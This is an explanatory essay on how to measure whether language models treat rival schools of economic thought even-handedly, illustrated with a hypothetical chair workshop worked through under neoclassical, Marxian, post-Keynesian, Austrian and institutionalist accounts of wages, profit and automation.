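# Measuring whether language models are even-handed between rival schools of economic thought

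## What does it mean for a language model to be even-handed between schools of economics?

Many economists belong to a school of economic thought, a tradition whose members share basic concepts, methods and questions. Economists from different schools can attribute the same fact to different causes. For example, they might give different answers to the question "Why do nurses earn less than bankers?"

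To explain what nurses and bankers are paid, a neoclassical economist would begin with how much revenue one more nurse or banker brings an employer and how scarce their skills are. A Marxian economist would begin with class, treating the nurse's wage as the cost of keeping a worker able to work and the bank's profits as a claim on value that workers elsewhere produced. A post-Keynesian would begin with each group's power in the contest over income. An Austrian would begin with the people who pay, because Austrians hold that a service has value only if someone values it. An institutionalist would begin with the rules and customs that hospitals and banks in a particular country follow when they set pay.

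These answers differ in framing, meaning the concepts, causes and questions an answer uses, as distinct from its conclusion. All five economists could agree that nurses deserve a raise and still frame the issue differently.

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, also has to use some framing. Developers train it in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. In post-training, developers use ratings of its answers to make it more likely to produce the kinds of answer that raters prefer. Developers don't have to choose a school of economics at either stage, but the finished model will still answer the nurse question in some school's terms. An even-handed model would treat the rival schools with comparable accuracy, depth and willingness to engage.

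### The five schools

Neoclassical economics explains prices and incomes through individual choice under scarcity, marginal changes and market equilibrium. It grew out of the work of William Stanley Jevons, Léon Walras and Carl Menger in the 1870s, and its central question, according to Exploring Economics' *Neoclassical Economics*, is how best to allocate limited resources. In an entry for Econlib, an online economics library, Duke University economist E. Roy Weintraub explains that a buyer keeps buying a good until the gain from one more unit balances what the buyer gives up for it, and a firm keeps hiring until the cost of one more employee balances the value of what that employee would produce. By his account, a theory that explains layoffs by the costs and benefits of laying off one more worker is neoclassical, but one that explains them by managers' changing tastes in employees is not.

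Marxian economists start from Karl Marx's *Capital* and ask how one class comes to live on the labour of another, and what this does to the economy over time. In *The Basics of Marxist Economics*, an interview by Brooks (2023), the Marxian economist Deepankar Basu identifies three distinctive elements: the view of capitalism as one class society among several in history, the contradiction between the wealth it creates and the needs it leaves unmet, and the expectation of recurring crisis. The unit of analysis is the class (Exploring Economics, *Marxian Political Economy*). In King's survey of the school, capital is primarily a relationship between wage workers and capitalists, and only secondarily a sum of money or a stock of machines.

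Post-Keynesian economists build on John Maynard Keynes and Michał Kalecki, and on the later work of Joan Robinson and Nicholas Kaldor. They hold that total spending determines output and employment, in the long run as well as the short. The school's society illustrates this with the paradox of thrift in its statement *Post-Keynesian Economics*. If everyone tries to save more at once, spending and output fall, and total saving may not rise. Because people cannot calculate the odds of future events, post-Keynesians study conventions and rules of thumb where a neoclassical economist would model the best possible choice.

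The Austrian school dates from Menger's *Principles of Economics* (1871), and its best-known later members are Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek. Rival economists in Germany coined the label as an insult. Austrians ask how people with separate purposes and partial knowledge coordinate. In another Econlib entry, which lists ten propositions of the school, Peter Boettke of George Mason University repeats Hayek's example of tin. When its price rises, users economise on it without needing to know whether demand rose or supply fell. Austrians reason in words from the purposes of individuals, add historical narrative, and aim to make events understandable more than to predict them.

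Institutionalism began in the United States with Thorstein Veblen, John Commons and Wesley Mitchell. Institutionalists study how habits and institutions evolve and shape behaviour. *The Approach of Institutional Economics* (Hodgson, 1998) compares their method to biology, where a few general principles guide the detailed study of particular organisms. Institutionalists therefore have no general theory of price. They treat prices as social conventions and study them in one kind of market at a time.

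### Neoclassical, mainstream and heterodox

Mainstream economics is whatever leading departments, journals and textbooks teach and publish, while neoclassical economics is a particular approach. *Neoclassical, mainstream, orthodox, and heterodox economics* (Dequech, 2007) bases the concept of the mainstream on prestige and influence. What counts as mainstream can therefore change. Hodgson points out that institutionalism, now well outside the mainstream, was dominant in American economics departments just after the First World War.

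Today's mainstream is largely neoclassical. Weintraub equates the two, defining neoclassical economics by three assumptions: people have rational preferences, individuals maximise utility while firms maximise profits, and everyone acts independently on full and relevant information. Hodgson's similar definition requires rational maximising with stable preferences, a focus on equilibrium, and the absence of chronic information problems. But Hodgson adds that some newer work, such as game theory (the study of choices that depend on what others choose), is at the edge of this definition or outside it. If that is right, some of what top departments publish is mainstream without being neoclassical.

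In *What is this 'school' called neoclassical economics?*, the economist Tony Lawson doubts that the term "neoclassical" is useful in its current sense. He finds that even careful writers disagree about whether the approach requires perfect knowledge, rational behaviour or equilibrium. On his account, an insistence on mathematical modelling unites the mainstream, while its theories and policy positions keep changing. Lawson then rebuilds a definition from Veblen, who coined the word, and applies it to economists who recognise that the economy evolves yet rely on methods that do not suit an evolving economy. Many heterodox economists may therefore be neoclassical, an awkward implication that Morgan (2015) discusses in *What's in a name?*

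"Heterodox" means outside the mainstream, and covers the Marxian, post-Keynesian, Austrian and institutionalist schools along with feminist, ecological and other approaches. *Should We Change How We Teach Heterodox Economics?* (Carment, 2026) calls the term a "diagnosis of exclusion". Dequech warns that there may be no positive content that all heterodox economists share.

The Austrian school is the hardest to place in the heterodox category. Menger helped start the marginal revolution that produced neoclassical economics, and Developing Economics' *Why So Hostile?* (2019) reports that many heterodox communities exclude Austrians, both because they tend to be marginalists and because they have different journals and conferences. The Association for Heterodox Economics, in *Heterodox Economics*, includes them. Allan Gruchy's 1987 use of the term "heterodox" covered only institutional, Marxian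 and post-Keynesian theories.

These disputes matter for measurement because somebody has to decide which answers count as neoclassical. Iazdi (2023), in *Vieses orto-heterodoxos e os algoritmos economistas do ChatGPT*, asked economists in Brazil to judge whether policy recommendations from ChatGPT had an orthodox or a heterodox bias. The economists disagreed about what the two words meant. There were also signs that the more strongly economists identified with either side, the more bias toward that side they saw. A score for "heterodox bias" may therefore depend on who reads the answers. It is safer to have readers record something narrower, such as whether an answer explains pay by the worker's marginal product, and to debate the labels afterwards.

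### Three things a test could measure

A model's default framing is the one it uses when the prompt names no school. A tester can find it by asking the nurse question many times, in many wordings that name no school, and recording which causes the answers cite. The default need not belong to one school. Carment, following the economists Samuel Bowles and Wendy Carlin, distinguishes between teaching several schools side by side and integrating their insights into a single account. A model could do either. Critics of integrated teaching fear that one school's assumptions, probably the neoclassical ones, will dominate, which could also happen when a model integrates schools in its answer.

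A separate question is how well a model presents a school's case when a user asks for it by name. Outsiders get such cases wrong in print. An article from the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) attributes to Marx the belief that one can objectively determine a service's value in use, and presents this as part of a way to work out what garbage collectors should earn relative to Wall Street bankers. Basu tells Brooks instead that Marx, like Adam Smith and David Ricardo, turned to the labour that goes into commodities because usefulness could not explain the ratios at which they exchange. A Marxian economist would reject an answer that repeated the FEE version, even if it read smoothly.

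Similar names are another source of error. New Keynesian economics is part of the mainstream and builds on optimising individuals, an approach post-Keynesians reject. The "new institutional economics" of Oliver Williamson is a postwar literature distinct from the institutionalist school of Veblen and Commons. A model asked for the post-Keynesian or institutionalist view can easily give a competent summary of the wrong school.

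A user may also press a model for a verdict on which explanation is right. Whether that verdict should favour one school depends partly on how settled economics is. Carment quotes Lawrence Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, who compares the laws of economics to those of engineering and says one set works everywhere. If Summers is right, treating five schools as equals would be false balance, which means presenting views as equally supported when the evidence for them is unequal. Carment also quotes the economist Yanis Varoufakis, who says economists disagree about almost all of economic life. Professional standing does not settle the question, because reputation is at best indirect evidence about who is right. Weintraub is describing reputation when comparing the status of non-neoclassical economists in English-speaking universities to that of flat-earthers in geography departments.

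A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose a model answers the plain nurse question only by explaining that bankers have scarcer skills and bring in more revenue per person. When asked for the Marxian explanation, it writes that a wage covers what workers need to go on working, that buying and selling financial assets creates no surplus value (the value workers produce beyond their wages), and that a bank's trading profits are therefore a claim on surplus produced elsewhere. Most Marxian economists could accept that as a start. When asked which account is right, the model declines to choose. It has presented the requested case well and stayed neutral in its verdict, but users won't see a second school's explanation unless they ask for one. This model would pass a test made up only of requests that name a school. Conversely, a model might open with a sentence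 on each of the five schools but, when asked for the full Marxian case, add little except that bankers are greedy.

### Why the schools do not run from left to right

Schools of economics do not line up along the scales that tests of political lean usually use, which run from left to right or from government to market. Austrians are heterodox, and Boettke concludes from their propositions that it is severely doubtful whether officials can intervene well in the economy at all. A model with a strong Austrian lean would therefore be both heterodox and pro-market.

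Neoclassical economics has a standard case for government action based on market failure, which occurs when markets left alone use resources badly. One cause is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Another is a public good, which people can use whether or not they pay. The teaching table in *Classicals versus Keynesians* (Moosavian, 2022) lists managing externalities and public goods among the interventions that neoclassical economists accept. Writing from the post-Keynesian side, Hein (2023) also grants in *Macroeconomics after Kalecki and Keynes* that orthodox economists make exceptions to free markets for external effects and natural monopolies.

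On a proposal that the state should raise nurses' pay, economists can argue for or against in either kind of framing:

| Framing | For | Against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neoclassical | Nursing benefits people other than the patient, so the market supplies too little of it and a subsidy helps | If pay rises above the market wage, hospitals hire fewer nurses |
| Heterodox | Post-Keynesian: higher wages raise spending, and with it output and employment | Austrian: officials lack the knowledge that market prices carry, so the wage they set will misdirect workers |

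Actual research mixes the framings. In a 2023 piece for the Stone Center at the City University of New York, Nancy Folbre and co-authors describe care workers as in many respects "the mirror image of bankers". Care workers cannot capture rents (income beyond what it takes to keep someone in a job), they benefit society far more than they benefit their individual clients, and they have less bargaining power than business-service workers with very similar education and experience. The underlying paper, *Wages of Power vs. Wages of Care* (2022), cites studies in which care jobs pay less even after researchers control for differences between workers such as education and experience.

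Rents and public goods are mainstream concepts, yet Carment names Folbre as an economist a heterodox course could start with. Mentioning bargaining power doesn't identify a school either. Macmillan's *Marginal Productivity and Wage Inequality*, part of an economics textbook, covers market power, efficiency wages (pay set above the market rate to get better work) and discrimination alongside talent and training. A scorer who counted every mention of power as heterodox would therefore label parts of a standard textbook heterodox.

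Schools that criticise capitalism also disagree about the state. Post-Keynesians want it to manage total demand. According to Exploring Economics, Marxian economists emphasise worker control and cooperatives, which change how production is organised, more than reducing inequality through taxes. In *What Is the Essence of Institutional Economics?*, Hodgson (2000) argues that a concern with policy cannot define institutionalism, and that its most important feature is the idea that society and its institutions form the individual. A model could therefore move a long way left on a policy questionnaire, from opposing a subsidy for nurses to supporting one, while giving neoclassical reasons for both positions.

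## How does each school explain value and wages?

Seeing how each school would explain the same payroll helps readers recognise whose reasons a model is giving. Each day, ten workers in a hypothetical workshop make 100 chairs, adding 1,000 to the value of the materials they use. The owner pays them 700 in wages, or 70 each, and keeps 300 as profit.

### The neoclassical wage

Neoclassical economists explain the price of a chair by scarcity and by what one more chair is worth to buyers. They apply the same reasoning to labour. Firms hire until one more worker brings in no more than the wage, and rival employers bid for any worker who brings in more, so the wage settles at the marginal product, the value that one more worker adds. Clark gave the classic statement of this idea in *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899), arguing that under perfectly free competition, pay tends to equal the part of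 the product that comes from the labour itself.

Suppose output is K^0.3 × L^0.7, where K is the amount of capital and L is the number of workers. There are 10 workers, and capital is measured in units that make output 1,000. The marginal product of labour is then 0.7 × 1,000/10, or 70. As a check, output would fall by about 71 if one worker left and rise by about 69 if one joined. If labour and capital are each paid their marginal product, the workers earn 700 in total and capital earns 0.3 × 1,000, or 300, which together equal the whole product. According to the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economics, Clark's great contribution was to show that paying every factor its marginal product uses up the whole product. That is true of this function because the exponents add up to one.

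Clark also thought the result was fair, since it gives everyone what they create. Ellerman (2025), in *Marginal Productivity Theory versus the Labor Theory of Property*, quotes a similar principle from Milton Friedman, who called it the capitalist ethic. But the explanation of wages does not depend on this ethical claim. Fiorito and Vatiero document that neoclassical economists were among those who attacked Clark's moral conclusions. A model can therefore explain a wage by marginal product without implying that the worker deserves no more.

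### What is K?

The main objection is that K, the quantity of capital, is supposed to help explain the interest rate, but measuring it requires an interest rate. Looms, ovens and vans have no common physical unit, so a single figure for capital has to be the sum of their money values, which depend on the interest rate. For example, a machine that earns 300 a year for ever is worth 3,000 when interest is 10% and 6,000 when it is 5%.

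Joan Robinson of Cambridge University pressed this point in 1953 and started a twenty-year dispute, mainly with economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Cohen and Harcourt (2003) explain in *Whatever Happened to the Cambridge Capital Theory Controversies?* that in a model with only one good, more capital always means a lower return on capital, and cheaper borrowing always favours methods that use more capital. With many kinds of capital goods, neither has to hold.

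The best-known counterexample comes from Paul Samuelson of MIT, who compared two ways of making a unit of champagne. Method A uses 7 units of labour two periods before the sale. Method B uses 2 units three periods before the sale and 6 units one period before it. If a unit of labour costs 1 and the interest rate is r, A costs 7(1+r)² and B costs 2(1+r)³ + 6(1+r).

| Interest rate per period | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cheaper method |
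| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 7.00 | 8.00 | A |
| 50% | 15.75 | 15.75 | Equal |
| 75% | 21.44 | 21.22 | B |
| 100% | 28.00 | 28.00 | Equal |
| 150% | 43.75 | 46.25 | A |

With no interest, A is cheaper because it needs less labour. At intermediate rates, B is cheaper. At very high rates, A is cheaper again because three periods of compound interest on B's early labour outweigh everything else. Economists call this return to an earlier method reswitching. Because of it, nobody can rank the two methods by how much capital they use without already knowing the interest rate.

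Samuelson (1966), in *A Summing Up*, conceded as a matter of logic that the old story, in which lower interest always leads to longer and more productive methods, "cannot be universally valid". Mises Daily's *The Reswitching Question* quotes his suspicion that a modern economy, with its many alternative techniques, probably still runs into diminishing returns.

One neoclassical reply is to list every machine separately instead of using a single K. Each input can then earn its marginal product, but Cohen and Harcourt point out that economists who did this gave up the claim that more capital means lower interest. Milana (2019), in *Refuting Samuelson's Capitulation on the Reswitching of Techniques*, argues that the interest rate was never the price of a capital input. When Milana plots the champagne costs against the rental prices of the intermediate goods, the two switches become one. This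 argument defends marginal productivity for particular goods, but it does not restore a one-way link between interest and technique.

Another reply is that reswitching is rare. Han and Schefold (2006), in *An empirical investigation of paradoxes*, searched 32 tables of what industries buy from one another and found one case. They found reverse capital deepening, where a lower interest rate goes with less capital per worker, in about 3.65% of the cases they tested. But Schefold (2023), in *The rarity of reswitching explained*, concludes that the efficient techniques leave almost no scope for substituting capital for labour, and hence no room for marginal productivity theory. Petri (2025), in *The Cambridge Critique and Professor Schefold*, doubts these findings of rarity because the data omit methods that firms could have adopted but did not, and adds that rarity would not supply the missing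 measure of K. The theory also requires demand for labour and capital to move in the opposite direction to their prices, but Zambelli (2017), in *The Aggregate Production Function is NOT Neoclassical*, finds that it does not.

Most macroeconomists still use a single K. Nunes-Pereira and Graça Moura (2024), in *On the survival of a flawed theory of capital*, attribute this to an implicit instrumentalism, the view that a model needs to be useful rather than true. The objection doesn't affect the workshop's wage of 70 if K is a number of identical lathes, but it casts doubt on the larger claim that profits across a whole economy reflect the scarcity of capital.

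### Marx's working day

Marxian economists trace value to labour. On their account, the owner buys labour-power, a worker's capacity to work for a day. As Marx explains in *Capital*, labour-power is worth as much as the goods an average worker habitually needs, plus the cost of training. The worker can produce more value than that in a day, and the owner keeps the difference.

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx divides the money a capitalist advances into constant capital (c), spent on machines and materials, and variable capital (v), spent on labour-power. Constant capital only passes its existing value on to the product. Labour adds new value, equal to v plus a surplus s. In the workshop, v is 700 and s is 300, so the rate of surplus value, s/v, is 43%. In a ten-hour day, each worker spends seven hours replacing the wage and three working for the owner.

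Marx describes the rate of surplus value (s/v) as an exact expression for the degree of exploitation. Exploitation here does not imply cheating, since the owner may pay the full value of the labour-power. This rate differs from the rate of profit. In Marx's example, c is £410 and v and s are £90 each, so the rate of surplus value is 100%, but the profit on the £500 advanced is 18%.

That difference leads to the transformation problem, the best-known difficulty in Marxian economics. For example, two workshops could each have the payroll above, but one uses up 300 in machines and materials and the other 1,300.

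| | Workshop 1 | Workshop 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital advanced (c + v) | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Surplus value | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Value of output | 1,300 | 2,300 | 3,600 |
| Profit rate if goods sell at their value | 30% | 15% | 20% |
| Price that gives both a 20% profit | 1,200 | 2,400 | 3,600 |

Investors will move from the second workshop to the first until both earn the same rate of profit. At that point neither product sells at its value. Marx accepted this in the third volume of *Capital*, but argued that the totals still match, as they do in the last column.

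The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk argued in *Karl Marx and the Close of His System* that this abandoned the theory. He said the law of value had to explain why one good exchanges for a certain amount of another, and that totals cannot explain this, just as the combined time of all the runners in a race cannot show by how much the winner beat a rival. Marx also argued that prices rise and fall with the labour a good needs. Böhm-Bawerk replied that this shows only that labour is one influence on price, which every economist accepted, not that it is the only one.

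Even the totals are in doubt. The table reprices the output but leaves machines and materials at their values, although the workshops must also buy these at market prices. *Main Concepts and Principles of Political Economy* (2023) reports that when Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz worked out the prices consistently, their sum no longer equalled the sum of values. According to Lyu's *Feasible Sets and the Transformation of Values* (2026), Samuelson and Ian Steedman later went further, arguing that labour values are unnecessary because technology and the real wage are enough to determine prices and profits.

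Marxians have answered in different ways. Supporters of the "new interpretation", developed by Gérard Duménil and Duncan Foley, no longer define the wage as a fixed basket of goods. They convert money into labour time using the economy's net output. If 100 hours of work produce net output worth 1,000, then each hour corresponds to 10, so wages of 700 correspond to 70 hours and profits of 300 to 30 hours. The conversion works whatever the relative prices are, though a critic can object that it works by definition.

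Andrew Kliman and Ted McGlone defend the temporal single-system reading, in which a firm's costs are what it paid when it bought its inputs. Today's price for a machine need not equal yesterday's, and Marx's totals can both hold. Lyu instead treats the rate at which skilled labour counts as simple labour as variable within limits, so both totals hold for a range of profit rates. These replies defend only the claim that profit as a whole comes from unpaid work, and none makes individual prices proportional to labour.

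### The post-Keynesian mark-up

Many post-Keynesians start from how firms set prices. If we ignore materials, each chair costs the workshop 7 in wages, and the owner adds a mark-up of 43% and charges 10. If m is the mark-up, the wage share is 1/(1+m), which here is 1/1.43, or 70%. The mark-up equals Marx's rate of surplus value here, because both are 300 divided by 700. Marxians interpret this number as a measure of unpaid labour, and post-Keynesians as a measure of the firm's market power.

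Kalecki argued that the mark-up depends on the "degree of monopoly", meaning how few firms dominate an industry, how much they compete through advertising instead of price, and how strong the unions are. This was his answer to the objection that a mark-up only restates the profit it should explain. The answer would be circular if the only evidence of monopoly were a high mark-up, but it becomes an explanation when researchers measure concentration or union strength separately and find that mark-ups vary with them.

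Robinson's own explanation applied to the whole economy. According to Backhouse (2014), she held that the rate of profit depends on how fast capital accumulates and on how much people save out of wages and out of profits.

Suppose the workshop is the entire economy, its workers spend all their wages and its owners save half their profits. If owners invest 150, profits must be 300, because saving must equal investment and only half of profits are saved. If the owners then raise the mark-up until profits take 40% of output, investment is still 150 and profits are still 300, but output falls to 750 and wages to 450. Spending determines total income, which the mark-up divides between wages and profits. What drives investment is harder to explain, and post-Keynesians point to uncertain expectations and what Keynes called "animal spirits".

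### The Austrian discount

Austrians hold that a chair has value because somebody wants it, and that the labour that made it has value only because the chair does. They use the term "imputation" for tracing an input's value back from its product. The owner usually pays wages before selling the chairs, so the wage depends on a forecast of their price. It also reflects time preference, the tendency to value a sum today above the same sum later.

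Suppose the chairs will sell in a year, the owner expects to receive 770, and interest is 10%. Competition among employers then pushes the day's wages to 770/1.1, or 700. If the chairs sell for 1,000, the owner's gain of 300 consists of 70 in interest and 230 in entrepreneurial profit, the reward for judging the market better than rivals.

Liberty Fund's *Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk argues that Marx ignored the fact* presents the same argument as a criticism of Marx. On this view, equal hours of labour should earn different rewards depending on how long the product then takes to finish. The three hours that Marx counts as unpaid would then include a charge for waiting.

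Critics question whether any evidence could count against this account, because nobody observes the owner's forecast directly and a suitable forecast can be found for any wage. Mises accepted that experience could not refute the core of economic theory, since he derived it from the fact that people act with a purpose. Other Austrian claims can be tested, such as the claim that goods that take longer to mature sell for more per hour of labour.

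The Austrian reply to Samuelson shows why testing is still difficult. The Mises Daily article concedes that Böhm-Bawerk was wrong if he assumed that methods can be ranked by their physical length, but defends the weaker claim that well-chosen longer methods generally yield more. The word "generally" makes this a claim about the real world but leaves open how many exceptions would refute it. The article also cites Israel Kirzner's argument that, in Mises's theory, interest comes from time preference alone. Reswitching does not threaten that theory, because the theory never relied on the productivity of capital.

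### Institutions and power

Institutionalists explain the 700 and the 300 by law, custom and bargaining power. According to Cohen and Harcourt, Veblen answered Clark by arguing that profit rests on the social power of capitalists, which lets them appropriate technical knowledge that society as a whole has built up.

Ellerman, whose own argument starts from property law, notes that the owner legally owns all the chairs, rather than the workers owning 70% of them. The owner also bears all the costs of making the chairs and would owe the wages even if the chairs burned. This position depends on who hires whom. When the carmaker Packard leased a Detroit body plant from its rival Chrysler in the 1950s, for example, Packard owned what the plant produced. If the ten workers leased the workshop for 300 a day, they would own the chairs and keep the same 700, but they would no longer be employees.

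Power is harder to measure. Economists often model bargaining by comparing what each side gets with what it would have without a deal. If the ten workers could earn 500 elsewhere and the owner would earn nothing without them, the deal creates a gain of 500. The workers get 200 of it, so their bargaining power is 0.4. If they could earn only 400 elsewhere, the same wages imply a power of 0.5. A critic can fairly object that this number is calculated from the wages it is supposed to explain. An institutionalist can reply by studying changes in the rules. If pay rises after a new bargaining law while technology and demand stay the same, the law is a plausible cause.

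Neoclassical economists have their own theory of employer power, monopsony, a term Robinson brought into economics in 1933. A monopsonist has few rival employers and must raise everyone's pay to attract one more worker, so it stops hiring while the marginal product is still above the wage. If e is the percentage rise in job applicants when pay rises by 1%, the wage equals the marginal product times e/(1+e).

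Suppose the workshop's output is K^0.16 × L^0.84 and e is 5. The marginal product of labor is then 84, and the wage is 84 × 5/6, which is again 70. Of the owner's 300, 160 is the marginal product of capital and 140 comes from paying workers less than their marginal product. Neoclassical theory can therefore explain the same wage in two ways.

### Why the same figures fit every school

Every account contains something an economist can choose after seeing how income is split, such as an exponent, a mark-up or a forecast. Real data don't necessarily remove this problem. Cohen and Harcourt cite Franklin Fisher, who showed that a function like K^0.3 × L^0.7 fits the data well as long as labour's share of income is steady, even when the underlying technology is inconsistent with any such function.

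The schools' accounts diverge when conditions change. Suppose a law raises the wage from 70 to 80 while the amount of capital stays fixed. In the competitive neoclassical version, the owner cuts staff until the marginal product reaches 80, which leaves about six of the ten workers. In the monopsony version, the marginal product was already 84, so the owner expands to about fourteen workers. In the post-Keynesian account, an owner who keeps the same mark-up raises the price of a chair from 10 to 11.43, and employment depends on total spending. A Marxian economist notes that the rate of surplus value falls to 25% if prices, hours and output stay the same, and expects owners to try to restore it by lengthening or intensifying the work. In the Austrian account, the owner now hires only workers who seem likely to bring in at least 88 next year.

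Even these predictions overlap. Job losses would be consistent with both the competitive neoclassical version and the Austrian one, and job gains could come from monopsony or from workers' extra spending. A model might therefore estimate the law's effect on jobs correctly without revealing its framing, which its explanation is more likely to show.

### The words that mark each school

Someone classifying a model's answers by school can begin with vocabulary. Some terms come from the schools' founding texts, though modern answers will rarely use Clark's own phrases, such as "final productivity".

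| School | Marker words | How it might explain the workshop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neoclassical | marginal product, marginal utility, factor of production, substitution, equilibrium wage | One more worker adds 70 a day, so the wage is 70 |
| Marxian | labour-power, surplus value, variable capital, necessary and surplus labour | Workers spend three hours of a ten-hour day working for the owner |
| Post-Keynesian | mark-up on unit cost, degree of monopoly, effective demand, saving out of profits | The owner adds 43% to labour cost, and spending decides how many chairs sell |
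| Austrian | imputation, time preference, roundabout production, entrepreneurial judgement | The owner pays 70 today for work expected to bring in 77 next year |
| Institutionalist | custom, habits, working rules, vested interests | The law makes the chairs the owner's, and pay follows local custom |

Words that the schools share, most clearly "exploitation", are more likely to mislead a coder. Neoclassical economists use "exploitation" to mean pay below the marginal product, so it is zero in the competitive workshop and 14 per worker under monopsony. Marxians calculate a rate of exploitation of 43% in both cases.

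"Profit" also means different things to different schools. A post-Keynesian counts the owner's whole 300 as profit. An Austrian subtracts interest first, and in the competitive neoclassical version the 300 is the return on capital, with no profit left over. "Capital" can refer to machines, a sum of money, a stage in a long production process or a relationship between classes. "Mark-up" also appears in standard monopoly theory, where 43% is the best choice for a firm that loses about 3.3% of its sales when it raises its price by 1%.

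"Surplus" is just as ambiguous, and so is "power", which standard textbooks also use. A coder therefore has to look at the cause an answer gives. "Few other firms are hiring, so the employer can pay less than the marginal product" is a neoclassical explanation, even though it is about power.

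## What does each school say automation does to jobs, wages and profits?

Suppose the owner of the chair workshop buys a machine that does the work of four of the ten workers. At the old wage of 70 a day, the payroll falls from 700 to 420. The schools disagree about whether the four will find other work at similar pay and whether owners as a group will end up richer.

### Old tasks and new tasks

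The standard neoclassical account is the task model, which Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) set out in *Automation and New Tasks*. They treat production as a list of tasks, such as sawing, sanding and bookkeeping, and ask which are done by people and which by machines. The wage bill, meaning everything employers pay for labour, equals value added times labour's share of it.

In the simplest version of the model, labour's share of income equals the share of tasks that people do, so the workers start with 70% of the tasks. When the machine takes over the tasks of four of the ten workers, people are left with 42% of all tasks. If value added stayed at 1,000, this displacement effect would cut the wage bill to 420.

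But the machine is cheaper than the workers it replaces, so value added grows, and employers need more labour for the remaining tasks. This is the productivity effect. In the workshop, value added must reach 1,667 to bring the wage bill back to 700. If it reaches only 1,200, the wage bill is 504, and all ten workers can have jobs only if average pay falls to about 50. If it reaches 2,000, the wage bill is 840 and average pay can rise to 84.

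The productivity effect depends on how much money the machine saves. If four workers cost 280 a day, a machine that does their work for 270 saves only 10, while one that does it for 50 saves 230, though both displace four people. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that displace workers but save little "so-so technologies", and give automated customer service as an example. In their model, these machines are a greater threat to wages than machines that save a lot, and automation is more likely to raise wages where labour is scarce and expensive.

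New tasks work in the opposite direction. If customers start ordering chairs to their own designs and people do the designing, labour's share of tasks might recover from 42% to 60%. With value added of 1,200, the wage bill would then be 720. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate how these effects have balanced out in the United States:

| Effect on the US wage bill per head, per year | 1947–87 | 1987–2017 |
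| --- | --- | --- |
| Productivity | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| New tasks | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Actual growth, including smaller effects | 2.5% | 1.33% |

Acemoglu and Restrepo infer displacement from changes in each industry's labour share that wages and the cost of capital cannot explain, and they assume competitive markets. If unions weakened or firms raised their mark-ups, this method would count the resulting fall in labour's share as displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo check their estimates against separate measures of automation, but a post-Keynesian could accept every figure in the table and still attribute part of the displacement to employers' power. There is more direct evidence on robots. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites a later estimate by the same economists that one more robot per thousand US workers lowers the share of people in work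 by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

Recent neoclassical papers on AI reach different conclusions about wages. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as the ability to do all economically valuable work with computing power. In the paper's model, as computing power grows without limit, wages come to depend on how much of it an employer would need to replace a worker. If replacing a chair-maker takes computing power that could otherwise produce output worth 90 a day, the chair-maker can earn up to 90 a day, however rich the economy becomes. Average wages end up higher than before AGI, but labour's share of income tends to zero.

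In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), wage growth depends on how easily one task can substitute for another. If substitution is hard, the productivity and displacement effects eventually cancel out and wages stagnate. If it is easy, machines never take over some of the tasks and wages keep growing. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) instead varies how easily AI can substitute for workers. Easier substitution of this kind hurts workers, and more AI lowers wages once the elasticity of substitution (how strongly firms switch between AI and workers when their relative costs change) exceeds about 3. A language model that predicts falling wages may therefore still be using a neoclassical framing.

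### Marx's falling rate of profit

Marxians ask how the machine affects the source of profit. Suppose the workshop uses up 500 a day in machines and materials. Including wages, the owner advances 1,200, so the profit rate is 300/1,200, or 25%. The new machine raises the daily cost of machines and materials to 1,100, but the workshop can now make 150 chairs with six workers, up from 100 chairs before. The cost of a chair falls from 12 to about 10.

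The first owner to install the machine can still sell at the old price of 15, so the 150 chairs bring in 2,250 and cost 1,520, a profit rate of 48%. Then competitors install the same machine and the price falls. On the Marxian account, each worker still adds 100 a day in new value, so the 150 chairs are now worth 1,100 plus 600, or 1,700. That leaves a profit of 180 on costs of 1,520. Each owner had a good reason to mechanise, but together they have lowered their profit rate from 25% to 12%. To restore it at these prices, they would have to cut daily pay from 70 to about 43.

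In 1961 the economist Nobuo Okishio published a theorem that most economists think refutes this argument. He showed that if owners adopt only techniques that cut costs at current prices, and real wages stay fixed, the new uniform rate of profit cannot be lower than the old one.

The 12% above combines old prices for machines and wages with a new price for chairs. To see what happens once every price has adjusted, imagine that chairs are the economy's only product and that owners pay for machines, materials and labour in chairs. (Economists usually use corn for this.) Before the machine, an owner advances 80 chairs and gets 100 back, a profit rate of 25%. Once the machine has spread, every owner, not just the first to adopt it, advances about 101 chairs and gets 150 back, a profit rate of 48%.

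One Marxian reply is that real wages do not stay fixed. Basu and Orellana, in *Marx after Okishio* (2022), derive conditions under which a cost-cutting technique lowers the profit rate when class struggle keeps the rate of exploitation constant. The workshop can illustrate this as well:

| After every owner has the machine | Profit rate |
| --- | --- |
| Owners paid the old prices for inputs and sell chairs at the new value | 12% |
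| All prices have adjusted, and each worker's real wage is unchanged | 48% |
| All prices have adjusted, and workers still receive 70% of new value | 18% |

In the last case, each remaining worker's pay almost doubles, from 4.7 chairs to 8.9. Workers need a strong bargaining position to win that much while a machine is replacing their colleagues. Basu (2024) finds that where labour is weak, the profit rate can fall after such a change only if capitalists chose the technique expecting real wages to fall. The Marxian prediction therefore depends on wage bargaining, which researchers can observe.

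Kliman (2005), in *The Okishio Theorem*, uses the temporal reading of Marx to reject the comparison itself. While prices keep falling, owners pay the old, higher price for inputs and receive the new, lower price for output. After a single innovation, this difference eventually disappears. In the workshop, with real wages fixed, the profit rate would be 12% in the first round and about 25% in the second, eventually approaching 48%. In Kliman's example, however, innovation never stops, and the profit rate falls from 22% to 15% while Okishio's measure rises from 22% to 25%.

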